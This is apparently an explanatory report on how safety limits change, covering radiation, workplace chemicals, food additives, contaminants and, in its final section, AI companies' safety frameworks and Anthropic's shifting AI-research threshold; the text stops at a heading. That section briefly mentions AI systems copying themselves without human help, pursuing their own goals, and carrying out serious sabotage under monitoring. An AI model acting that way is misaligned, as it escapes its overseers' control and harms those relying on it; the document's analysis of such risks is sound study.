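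FDA repeatedly extended the provisional listing of colours. In 1977, it required new long-term animal tests for 31 colours and set a deadline of January 1981. When the tests took longer, it moved the deadline again. Opponents sued, arguing that a transition meant to be short could not last more than twenty years, but the D.C. Circuit sided with FDA in 1982. Most of the colour lakes, which are dyes fixed to a solid such as aluminium hydroxide so that they don't dissolve, are still provisional in 2026, after 66 years.

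Despite the repeated extensions, FDA removed many colours from the provisional list. It removed Red No. 2 in 1976, after a flawed rat study suggested that high doses might cause cancer. Red No. 2 is amaranth, which the EU still allows in a few products under the reduced ADI of 0.15. Each extension prolonged people's exposure to colours that later failed as well as to harmless ones that passed, and FDA could not know which were which until the tests were finished.

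FDA permanently approved Red No. 3, or erythrosine, for food in 1969 but kept its use in cosmetics on the provisional list. Male rats that ate very large amounts later developed thyroid tumours. Under the Delaney Clause, FDA may not approve a colour that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In 1990 FDA ended the provisional uses, so manufacturers could no longer put Red No. 3 in lipstick, though they could still put it in sweets.

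FDA said in 1990 that it would also revoke the permanent approval, which required a separate procedure. It did so in January 2025, after consumer groups petitioned it in 2022. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye. The provisional approval was much easier to withdraw than the permanent one, even though the evidence was identical and people swallow far more of the dye in food.

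The evidence that Red No. 3 harms people is weak. FDA says the tumours arise through a hormonal mechanism specific to male rats. JECFA responded to the same concern by cutting the ADI instead of banning the dye. The ADI was 2.5 in 1974 and fell through a series of temporary values to 0.05, before JECFA settled on 0.1 in 1990. JECFA based that final increase on a study of thyroid hormones in human volunteers.

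### Contaminants and packaging chemicals

For contaminants that build up in the body, JECFA usually sets a provisional tolerable weekly intake. It is provisional because there are few data on people who consume amounts close to the limit. Unlike a temporary ADI, it has no deadline, and no company is required to submit a study to the committee.

| Substance | Earlier limit | Later limits |
|---|---|---|
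| Lead, µg/kg a week | 50 for adults (1972) | 25 for children (1986) and everyone (1993), withdrawn (2010) |
| Methylmercury, µg/kg a week | 3.3 (1972) | 1.6 (2003) |
| Aluminium, mg/kg a week | 7 (1988) | 1 (2006), 2 (2011) |
| PFOA, ng/kg a week | 10,500 (2008) | 6 (2018), 4.4 for four PFAS combined (2020) |
| Bisphenol A, µg/kg a day | 10 (2002) | 50 (2006), 4 (2015), 0.0002 (2023) |

The first three rows are JECFA's limits. The last two are European.

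#### Lead

In 2010, JECFA withdrew its limit for lead of 25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a week because that intake could lower children's IQ by at least three points and raise adults' blood pressure. It did not set a new limit because it found no amount of lead without an effect in the data.

Withdrawing the limit for lead meant that no amount was acceptable, though in a table it could look like the end of a restriction. Regulators have since tried to keep lead as low as they reasonably can. The international food standards body set a maximum of 0.01 mg/kg for infant formula in 2014, but not all limits for individual ingredients have been tightened to match. JECFA's 2026 review calculated that if phosphates in formula contained as much lead as their specifications allow, babies who drink a lot of it could take in 2.1 to 5.7 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. JECFA associates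 an intake of 1.9 micrograms per kilogram a day with a loss of three IQ points across a population. It had limited evidence that manufacturers of one phosphate could meet a limit about eight times lower, and asked for more data before changing the rest.

#### Aluminium

The limit for aluminium is the one in the table that JECFA cut and then partly restored. In 2006, JECFA learned that aluminium could affect reproduction and the developing nervous system at lower doses than it had thought. The lowest dose with an effect was about 50 mg/kg a day, and no good study had found a harmless one, so JECFA used an extra factor of 3:

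50 ÷ (100 × 3) × 7 ≈ 1.2 mg/kg a week, rounded to 1

By 2011, a new rat study had identified a harmless dose of 30 mg/kg a day:

30 ÷ 100 × 7 = 2.1 mg/kg a week, rounded to 2

JECFA doubled the limit, even though the new starting dose was lower than the old one, because it no longer needed the extra factor. EFSA kept the 1 mg/kg limit it had adopted in 2008. JECFA's new limit is still well below the original 7 mg/kg.

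#### PFAS

EFSA's limits for PFAS in food fell even faster than EPA's for drinking water. In 2008, EFSA set a limit for PFOA of 1,500 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, based on animal studies. In 2018, it set a provisional limit based on studies of people. Its 2020 limit covers PFOA, PFOS and two related chemicals combined, and is based mainly on weaker vaccine responses in one-year-olds in Germany. EPA also used weaker vaccine responses in 2022.

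Babies receive much of their PFAS through breast milk, so EFSA worked backwards from the amount in the children's blood to estimate how much their mothers could have eaten in earlier years. The result was 0.63 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, or 4.4 a week. Some Europeans take in more than that.

#### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A is an ingredient of hard plastics and of the linings of food cans, and small amounts pass into food. Its limit went up before it went down. In 2002, the EU committee divided a harmless dose of 5 mg/kg by 500, including an extra factor of 5 for gaps in the data. EFSA removed the extra factor in 2006 after researchers completed a large study of two generations of mice. So far, bisphenol A was behaving like stevia:

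5 mg ÷ 500 = 10 micrograms, then 5 mg ÷ 100 = 50 micrograms

In 2015, EFSA switched to a study that showed changes in the kidneys of mice. It converted the dose to its human equivalent and divided by 150, which included a factor of 6 for possible effects on the breast, brain, immune system and reproduction. It called the resulting limit temporary because a large American study was still under way:

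609 micrograms ÷ 150 ≈ 4 micrograms

With so much extra caution built in, this limit should have been a good candidate for an increase. In 2023 EFSA instead cut it by a factor of 20,000. In mice, very small doses of bisphenol A had increased the number of a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. The human equivalent of the starting dose was now 8.2 nanograms:

8.2 nanograms ÷ 50 ≈ 0.2 nanograms, or 0.0002 micrograms

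A safety factor of 6 for unknown effects gives little protection if one of those effects appears at a dose tens of thousands of times lower. The committee's range of possible doses had been far too narrow.

The case for the new limit depends on whether an increase in these cells is harmful. EFSA argued that it could lead to allergies and autoimmune disease. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment thought the evidence for that link was too weak and proposed a limit of 0.2 micrograms, a thousand times EFSA's figure. The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA's method. Nearly everyone in Europe was exposed to more than EFSA's limit, often at least 100 times more, so the EU could not enforce it by slightly reducing the amounts in packaging. In December 2024, the EU banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food.

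### Why additives loosen more often

Additives and contaminants often go before the same committees, but the evidence reaches those committees in different ways.

Companies that sell additives gain from higher limits. A sweetener company can look up which study JECFA wants, pay for it, and expect the ADI to double if the study finds no harm. Lead isn't sold as a food ingredient, so nobody pays for studies to show that a little more of it would be safe. Most new research on contaminants comes from scientists who are looking for harm, and they publish when they find it.

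That could also bias the record for additives upward, if companies withheld unfavourable results. The EU has made withholding them harder. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, and similar rules apply to re-evaluations, according to Smeraldi (2024), in *(Re)-evaluations of food additives*. An additive can also now lose its approval if nobody supplies the data EFSA asks for. But JECFA depends on the data that sponsors choose to send.

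Whether a limit gets stricter or looser also depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Many ADIs start from the highest dose given to the animals, as with monk fruit. Unless a new kind of harm turns up, the true harmless dose is at least that high, so more testing can only raise the ADI or leave it unchanged. For lead, mercury and PFAS, researchers can measure the contaminant in thousands of people's blood and compare it with their children's test scores or antibodies. Such studies can detect small effects that a rat study would miss, at levels to which people are already exposed, so there is often little or no safety margin left to relax.

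Finally, regulators can ban an additive that looks dangerous. The EU removed Red 2G and titanium dioxide from its list of permitted additives instead of giving them a much lower ADI, so the additives that remain tend to be those with reassuring later studies. Regulators can't ban mercury from the food supply, so committees keep reviewing it and lower its limit each time new evidence of harm appears.

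## What drove the revisions?

New evidence explains the direction of most of the revisions in the previous sections, but not their timing and size as well. Timing and size depended more on what industry could manage, who had to pay, and how hard the rule was to change. Officials' fear of blame also played some part, though it pushed toward both tighter and looser limits.

### The cases side by side

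The table compares 19 limits from the earlier sections. It counts only changes to the limits themselves, not proposals. "Who paid" means whoever bore most of the cost of meeting the limit, of the studies used to raise it, or of leaving it unchanged.

| Limit | First and latest value | Overall change | Tightened / loosened | Set by | Who paid | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation, workers | 700 mSv a year (1925), 20 (1990) | 35 times stricter | 4 / 0 | Expert committees | Employers | Inherited damage, then cancer |
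| Radiation, lens of the eye | 150 mSv a year, 20 (2011) | 7.5 times stricter | 1 / 0 | ICRP | Employers | Cataracts at lower doses |
| Caesium, reindeer, Norway | 600 Bq/kg (1986), none (2025) | Removed | 1 / 2 | National authorities | Herders, taxpayers | Most people eat little of it |
| Caesium, reindeer, Sweden | 300 Bq/kg (1986), 1,500 (1987) | 5 times looser | 0 / 1 | Food agency | Herders, taxpayers | Most people eat little of it |
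| Caesium, most food, Japan | 500 Bq/kg (2011), 100 (2012) | 5 times stricter | 1 / 0 | Health ministry | Producers, taxpayers | Extra safety, peace of mind |
| Caesium, food imports, Europe | 600 Bq/kg (1986), 600 (2020) | None | 0 / 0 | European Community, then EU | Exporters | Old assessment still valid |
| Benzene, workplaces | 100 ppm (1946), 0.02 (2024) | 5,000 times stricter | 6 / 0 | ACGIH | Employers | Blood damage, leukaemia |
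| Vinyl chloride, US workplaces | 500 ppm, 1 (1974) | 500 times stricter | 1 / 0 | OSHA | PVC industry | Workers' deaths |
| Beryllium, US workplaces | 2 µg/m³ (1949), 0.2 (2017) | 10 times stricter | 1 / 0 | US government | Employers | Lung disease |
| Most other US workplace limits | 1968 values, still in force | None | 1 / 1 | OSHA | Exposed workers | Court required proof for each substance |
| PFOA, US drinking water | 400 ppt (2009), 4 (2024) | 100 times stricter | 3 / 0 | EPA | Water suppliers | Studies of people, cancer |
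| Arsenic, US drinking water | 50 µg/l (1942), 10 (2001) | 5 times stricter | 1 / 0 | Public Health Service, then EPA | Water suppliers | Cancer |
| Ozone, US air | 0.08 ppm over 1 hour (1971), 0.070 over 8 (2015) | Slightly looser | 3 / 1 | EPA | Industry | Reduced lung function |
| Steviol sweeteners | 2 mg/kg a day (2004), 4 (2008) | 2 times looser | 0 / 1 | JECFA | Sweetener makers | Missing studies arrived |
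| Saccharin, EU | 3.8 mg/kg a day, 9 (2024) | 2.4 times looser | 0 / 1 | EFSA | Sweetener makers | Rat tumours not relevant to people |
| Sunset Yellow, EU | 2.5 mg/kg a day, 4 (2014) | 1.6 times looser | 1 / 1 | EFSA | Food makers | New study found no harm to sperm |
| Lead in food | 50 µg/kg a week (1972), withdrawn (2010) | No amount acceptable | 3 / 0 | JECFA | Food producers | Lower IQ, higher blood pressure |
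| Aluminium in food | 7 mg/kg a week (1988), 2 (2011) | 3.5 times stricter | 1 / 1 | JECFA | Food producers | Reproductive harm, then a better study |
| Bisphenol A, EU | 10 µg/kg a day (2002), 0.0002 (2023) | 50,000 times stricter | 2 / 1 | EU committee, then EFSA | Packaging makers | Immune changes in mice |

These limits tightened 30 times and loosened 10 times. Eleven limits ended up stricter than they started, six ended up looser, and two ended up where they began. The ideal committee described earlier would have tightened a cautious limit only about one time in six.

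The ozone standard counts as looser than the original, even though EPA tightened it three times. If 0.12 ppm over one hour is roughly equal to 0.09 ppm over eight hours, the original limit of 0.08 ppm over one hour equals about 0.06 ppm over eight hours, which is slightly stricter than today's 0.070 ppm.

The table over-represents famous cases, which makes tightening look more common than it was. Historians and campaigners write about benzene and lead because these turned out to be dangerous, and rarely about solvents whose limits never changed. Benzene alone accounts for six of the 30 cuts.

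Systematic counts show less change. Seven of the eight workplace lists that Schenk and colleagues followed became stricter for existing substances, but slowly. ACGIH's limits fell by 1.5% a year, compared with about 10% a year for benzene. Of the 21 sweeteners and colours that EFSA re-evaluated, ten kept their limit, six ended up with a lower one and five with a higher one. Cuts therefore outnumber increases for workplace limits but are about even with them for additives, and many limits don't change.

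### Do limits follow the evidence?

The simplest explanation is that limits change because scientists learn more. Lambert, in *Radiation* (2001), describes radiation controls as slowly evolving with knowledge of how radiation affects tissue, and ACGIH's leaders say much the same about their own limits. If they are right, each change should come soon after a study that points in the same direction.

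Limits usually moved in the direction that new evidence supported. Animal experiments led the Manhattan Project to cut its plutonium limit, and new studies led to higher limits for stevia and Sunset Yellow. Among the exceptions, ACGIH raised its arsenic limit in the year that researchers reported cancers among arsenic workers. Japan's 2012 cut in its caesium limit didn't follow any discovery about caesium.

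The timing fits much less well. OSHA cut the vinyl chloride limit within a year of learning about the workers' deaths, but EPA lowered the arsenic limit 33 years after the first large study in Taiwan. Lambert also says that limits often lagged behind clear evidence, and gives an early example. By 1934, writers on the subject had counted more than 200 radiologists who had died of cancers attributed to radiation. That year, an international committee still based its dose limit on the absence of visible injury. Many of those radiologists had probably received far more than the limit allowed, so their deaths didn't prove it was too high, but they did show that cancer was the harm to look for.

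Delay is sometimes reasonable, because a single study can be wrong. In 1958 the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays during pregnancy to leukaemia in children. Medical authorities rejected the finding until other researchers repeated it. Lambert cites an estimate that these X-rays caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States. At that rate, each year spent waiting for confirmation led to hundreds more cases across the two countries.

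### Does fear of blame create a ratchet?

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued that regulation behaves like a ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction. The public blames officials when a product they allowed hurts someone, but rarely for the cost of an unnecessary rule, which is spread over many firms and customers. Officials therefore have good reason to add a rule after each scandal and little reason to remove one.

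US regulations filled more than 170,000 pages in 2012. To explain their growth, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, quotes two economists who say that politicians react to events such as reports of tainted food by adding new rules on top of old ones. But a page count can't show whether any particular limit became stricter.

If the ratchet theory is right, limits should tighten quickly after bad news and loosen slowly, if ever, after good news. The saccharin limit fits this pattern well, since JECFA halved it in 1977 and took 16 years to restore it. Britain kept testing sheep for caesium long after the tests had stopped reducing anyone's dose by much. The Safe Drinking Water Act even requires revised standards to protect health at least as well as the ones they replace.

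EFSA raised four of its six existing sweetener limits, and Norway and Sweden both relaxed their limits for reindeer meat within about a year of the Chernobyl accident, when fear of radiation was presumably high. EPA loosened its ozone standard under pressure over cost. In each case, a small, identifiable group stood to gain from a higher limit. Sweetener companies, herders and oil companies can make sure officials hear about the costs of strict limits, so it is often wrong to assume that nobody blames officials for those costs.

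Fear of blame from the public or industry can also discourage officials from tightening a limit. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), summarise an argument from 1987 about why agencies prefer not to respond to signs of harm. Once an agency admits that a hazard exists, people expect it to act and may ask why it didn't act earlier. Industry may accuse it of creating hysteria.

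### How common are false alarms?

If regulators overreact out of fear, there should be many restrictions on things that later proved harmless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

The researchers searched publications and websites and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation, most of them from a handful of authors. They compared each case with reviews by international scientific bodies, or with national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

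To count as a false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67%. Only four of the 88 cases passed, as the list in Hansen and Tickner's later chapter shows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
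| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Cyclamate |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Of the four cases, saccharin is the most similar to the limits in this history. Another was the 1976 US campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The other two were the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned on a large scale.

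Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them shouldn't prevent precautions. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original study called some risks "real" without evidence of actual harm. He says it treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% of the cases to 41%.

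The study has a bigger problem as a test of the ratchet theory. It examines whether a risk was real, but a limit can be much too strict even when the risk is real. Radioactive caesium is a real hazard, so the British sheep controls would not count as a false alarm even in their last years. If a ratchet exists, it probably produces this kind of excess most often.

The European Environment Agency published the 2013 chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series about slow responses to hazards. According to the agency's introduction to that volume, the first volume (2001) examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. It drew twelve lessons from its cases. The trade website Agriculture XPRT lists 14 of the cases, including radiation, benzene, asbestos and mad cow disease.

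All the cases in that first volume were hazards that authorities had neglected despite warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but found none of the replies suitable. In the second volume they added the chapter on false alarms, and PreventionWeb reports that five of its stories show the benefits of acting quickly.

*Late lessons* is good evidence that authorities can ignore a warning for decades, and it describes how they do so. It can't show how often warnings turn out to be right, because the editors chose hazards that had already caused harm. Hansen and colleagues examined alleged false alarms chosen by critics of regulation, which makes it more striking that so few proved to be false alarms. Estimating how often warnings are right would require following every warning published in a given year for decades.

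### Do limits settle where industry can comply?

Castleman and Ziem blamed corporate influence for weak workplace limits, and Roach and Rappaport concluded that those limits reflected what industry could already achieve. If the same is true of other limits, they should fall when controls or instruments improve, and stop falling where compliance becomes expensive.

Many of the limits depended on what was practical at the time. EPA set its PFOA limit at the lowest concentration that laboratories could measure reliably, and WHO's arsenic guideline depends on what treatment can achieve. Japan cut its caesium limit once most food could meet the new one. Lambert says that after the Second World War, radiation experts had to set limits that did not appear to restrict the growth of nuclear power and weapons. Even so, ICRP cut the limit for workers by two thirds during that growth. Either the industry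 had less influence than Lambert suggests, or it could already keep most doses below the new limit.

Feasibility can also affect a limit without any lobbying. The US Government Accountability Office explains in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA must show, for every affected industry, that employers can meet a standard both technically and financially. OSHA considers a standard affordable if the industry can remain profitable and competitive in the long run.

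It is hard to find out what an industry can really do. The vinyl chloride industry had doubts about a limit of 50 ppm, but less than ten years later it was meeting a limit of 1 ppm. In *Justice Denied*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, McGarity (2013) said that OSHA's cotton dust standard even ended up benefiting the textile industry. Firms often don't look for cheaper controls until they have to, so cost estimates made before a rule takes effect can be much too high.

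EFSA's limit for bisphenol A and EPA's 2022 advisory for PFOA don't fit the theory, because both were far below what was practical at the time. Neither directly bound companies. Scientific advisers can ignore feasibility more easily when someone else has to turn their number into a rule. ACGIH's limits were also advisory, but its committee included people from the companies that would have to meet them.

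### Does procedure freeze limits?

Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, helped popularise the term "ossification" for how American rulemaking became slow and rigid. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), he argued that added procedures, analyses and outside reviews were pushing agencies to make policy in other ways.

According to his 2013 testimony, an agency has to answer every significant objection, because a court may send the whole rule back if it misses one. Opponents therefore hire consultants to attack every detail. After going through this once, an agency has "every incentive to leave well enough alone" rather than revise an existing rule. Temporary rules can also become permanent. An "interim final" rule takes effect before the public can comment on it, and the agency may never replace it.

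GAO examined 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months to complete, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials blamed the growing number of required steps, changes in priorities, and courts that demand more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies.

The fastest of the 58 was the mass update of exposure limits in 1989. OSHA saved time by not analyzing each substance separately, which is also why it lost in court.

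GAO found no steady slowdown in how long OSHA took to issue standards. The average was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. But the number of standards issued fell from 24 in the 1980s to 10 in the 2000s, and the averages leave out standards that OSHA had not finished, such as the one for beryllium, which it had been working on since 2000 and did not issue until 2017.

OSHA worked faster when it had a deadline. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards, and these took OSHA an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. EPA officials told GAO that the legal requirement to review air standards regularly had helped them, whereas OSHA has no such requirement. McGarity is less convinced that review dates work on their own, and says that EPA has rarely completed its five-yearly air reviews unless a lawsuit forced it to.

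Other researchers doubt that ossification is widespread. Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), compared rules from the US Interior Department before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification supposedly set in. They found the evidence for a serious problem "mixed at best", because agencies were still issuing many rules fairly quickly. McGarity replies that most rules are minor and that his argument concerns the few that industry will spend heavily to fight. He accepts that EPA has little trouble issuing hundreds of pesticide tolerances a year, and since these are also safety limits, safety limits are not always slow to change.

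*Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), which McGarity co-wrote with Wagner, West and others, found that agencies revise their rules more often than people think. Of 183 rules from OSHA, EPA and the Federal Communications Commission, the agencies had revised 73% at least once. For OSHA alone, the figure was just over half.

Many of these revisions were tiny, such as an OSHA correction that changed "of" to "or". But EPA also exempted a whole group of cleaning solvent users from a permit requirement without first asking for public comment. Only a third of the revisions went through the full comment process, and regulated companies prompted many of them. An agency may therefore find it easier to adjust exemptions and test methods than to change the exposure limit, and a list of limits would not show those adjustments.

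Two comparisons help separate the effect of procedure from the effect of evidence. OSHA and ACGIH began with the same list of limits and had access to the same science, but only ACGIH could change a limit by committee decision, and its limits ended up much lower. FDA used the same evidence to end the provisional uses of Red No. 3 and, 35 years later, to revoke the dye's permanent approval.

But procedure doesn't explain everything. ACGIH also left many of its limits unchanged for years, though neither courts nor the White House obstructed it. A volunteer committee with hundreds of substances to cover will leave most of them alone in any given year.

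### What separated limits that tightened, loosened or froze

Limits usually tightened when they had started with little margin for error and researchers could study people already exposed, as with benzene, lead and radiation. Evidence of harm put pressure on the authorities to act, and the cost of controls or the sensitivity of instruments often determined how low they set the new limit.

Limits loosened most readily when they contained an extra safety factor for a specific gap in the data and a company would profit from filling that gap. Stevia is the clearest example. The reindeer limits, by contrast, rose because they threatened a small group's livelihood and did little for most consumers.

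Limits stayed the same when nobody had to review them, or when a change required new proof for every substance. An expiry date helped only if missing it had consequences. Officials kept renewing the European import limits and the American list of provisional colours. JECFA, however, could withdraw a temporary intake limit if nobody supplied the missing study.

The same limit can freeze and later tighten, as the American limit for arsenic in drinking water did once Congress had set a deadline.

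## How have AI capability thresholds been revised since 2023?

When AI companies revise their safety frameworks, they weaken about three existing commitments for every one they strengthen, but they also add many new ones. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

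### Counting the changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects 43 versions of frameworks from the twelve companies that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Nine of the files replaced an earlier text without a new version number, two of them with material changes. Seven companies have issued at least two numbered or dated versions, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 12 of these revisions commitment by commitment.

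A commitment, in this study, is any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether the word is "must", "will" or only "may". For each one in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

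- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how firm the obligation is
- how much the company will disclose
- what follows from a result

Of 306 existing commitments that changed, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230, or 75%.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
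| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, two drafts in February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

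(The rows add up to 307 changed commitments, one more than the total Zhu gives.)

Three revisions strengthened more than they weakened: DeepMind's latest, Meta's, and a small one by xAI. The overall result doesn't depend on any single company, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever one is left out.

The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments because they have no earlier version to compare with. If all of them count as tightening, only 48% of all changes weakened a framework. That is probably too generous, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a dropped promise to stop. Still, the frameworks gained commitments as well as losing them.

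Zhu mainly wanted to know whether readers could find out about the changes from the company's own changelog or announcement. Eight of the 12 revisions came with one. For 64% of the changes in those eight, the company's account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it didn't even mention the kind of commitment involved. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that they were hiding anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

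### How far to trust the count

The language model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed about a third of the 710 entries individually, spot-checked the rest, and re-examined 249 entries on which repeated runs had disagreed with the codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries and classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85% in Zhu's final codes for the same sample. The finding that most changes were weakenings therefore seems reliable, but the exact share could be several points too high. All the coders also followed Zhu's rules, under which a commitment counts as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and laxer in another. Without such mixed cases, the share falls to 70%.

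A bigger limitation is that the count gives every change the same weight. Dropping one named item from a list of tests adds one to the total, and so does dropping a promise to pause. The count is good evidence of the direction in which companies edit, but it can't measure how much protection people gained or lost.

The table also omits most of Anthropic's smaller revisions. Anthropic published redlines, or marked-up copies, for five of them, and Zhu left these out of the 12 because a redline already shows every edit. Zhu did trace one of them separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments, including one to the definition of a major threshold.

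The earlier *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The study found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", but according to Zhu, it listed the changes between versions for only two companies.

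The low scores help explain why it is hard to say how much the thresholds have moved. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company can change what "severe" means without editing the text, whereas any change to a chemical limit of 10 ppm is clearly an increase or a decrease. To set a standard short of perfection, Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Both studies examine what companies wrote, which may be stricter or laxer than what they do.

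### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

AI that can do AI research could quickly lead to other dangerous abilities, so several companies have set a threshold for it. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and has redefined it four times since.

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No AI research threshold, only one for autonomous replication |
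| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Upper level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Doubled progress "in aggregate AI capabilities", not doubled productivity |
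| 3.4 | July 2026 | "Double the rate of progress", with AI a plausible cause and further acceleration likely, or AI that can replace the whole research staff |

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic tested for this ability with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing instead of stronger safeguards. In the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for stronger safeguards. The changelog cites no new test results for this change of judgement.

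Version 2.0 also removed the policy's closest equivalent to a safety factor, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). The buffer was meant to ensure that tests gave a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Anthropic found that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be and asked for informal estimates instead, whereas a chemical regulator with equally poor data would normally make the safety factor larger.

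At the same time, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Its most recent round had been three days late. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and that the three-month deadline forced teams to test often rather than well. That argument is reasonable, but a model can improve a lot in three months.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the research threshold into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

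Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the entry-level threshold, which had called for action once AI could replace a junior researcher. Under the current version, 3.4, AI must be able to either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, or double the rate of progress to meet the threshold.

Anthropic's current policy keeps part of what the lower threshold required, but under a different threshold. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The current policy has a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, and Anthropic promises to report on those systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring. Anthropic also says that adding earlier or more measurable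 research thresholds may be sensible, though it has not done so.

### What does "double" mean?

Readers soon noticed that the wording in version 3.0 was ambiguous. It could mean that AI had doubled the productivity of researchers, or that AI's abilities were improving twice as fast. In April, Anthropic edited the wording to specify the second meaning and described the change as a clarification.

The two readings imply very different thresholds. Doubling the speed at which researchers write code would not double progress, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling progress without a faster increase in computing power would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. In her simple model, researchers' work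 would have to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. She thinks the figure today may be nearer ten, because the easiest discoveries get used up sooner. On these numbers, the rejected reading would have put the threshold several times lower, and Anthropic would probably have crossed it long before November.

In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity in version 3.4. It decided that AI would not cross the threshold by making progress much faster than it would otherwise be if the overall pace stayed the same because other sources of progress had slowed.

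The policy's own example helps show what that excludes. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, or growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Now suppose that good ideas become harder to find, so that growth without AI would have dropped to threefold a year. That is half the old pace, since two years of threefold growth make ninefold. If AI brings growth back up to ninefold a year, it has doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because total growth is no higher than before.

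Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't show. The argument is sound, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half of its progress, which is a separate risk if the AI is untrustworthy. In both edits, Anthropic made the threshold clearer and chose the interpretation under which a company would reach it later.

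### The promise to stop

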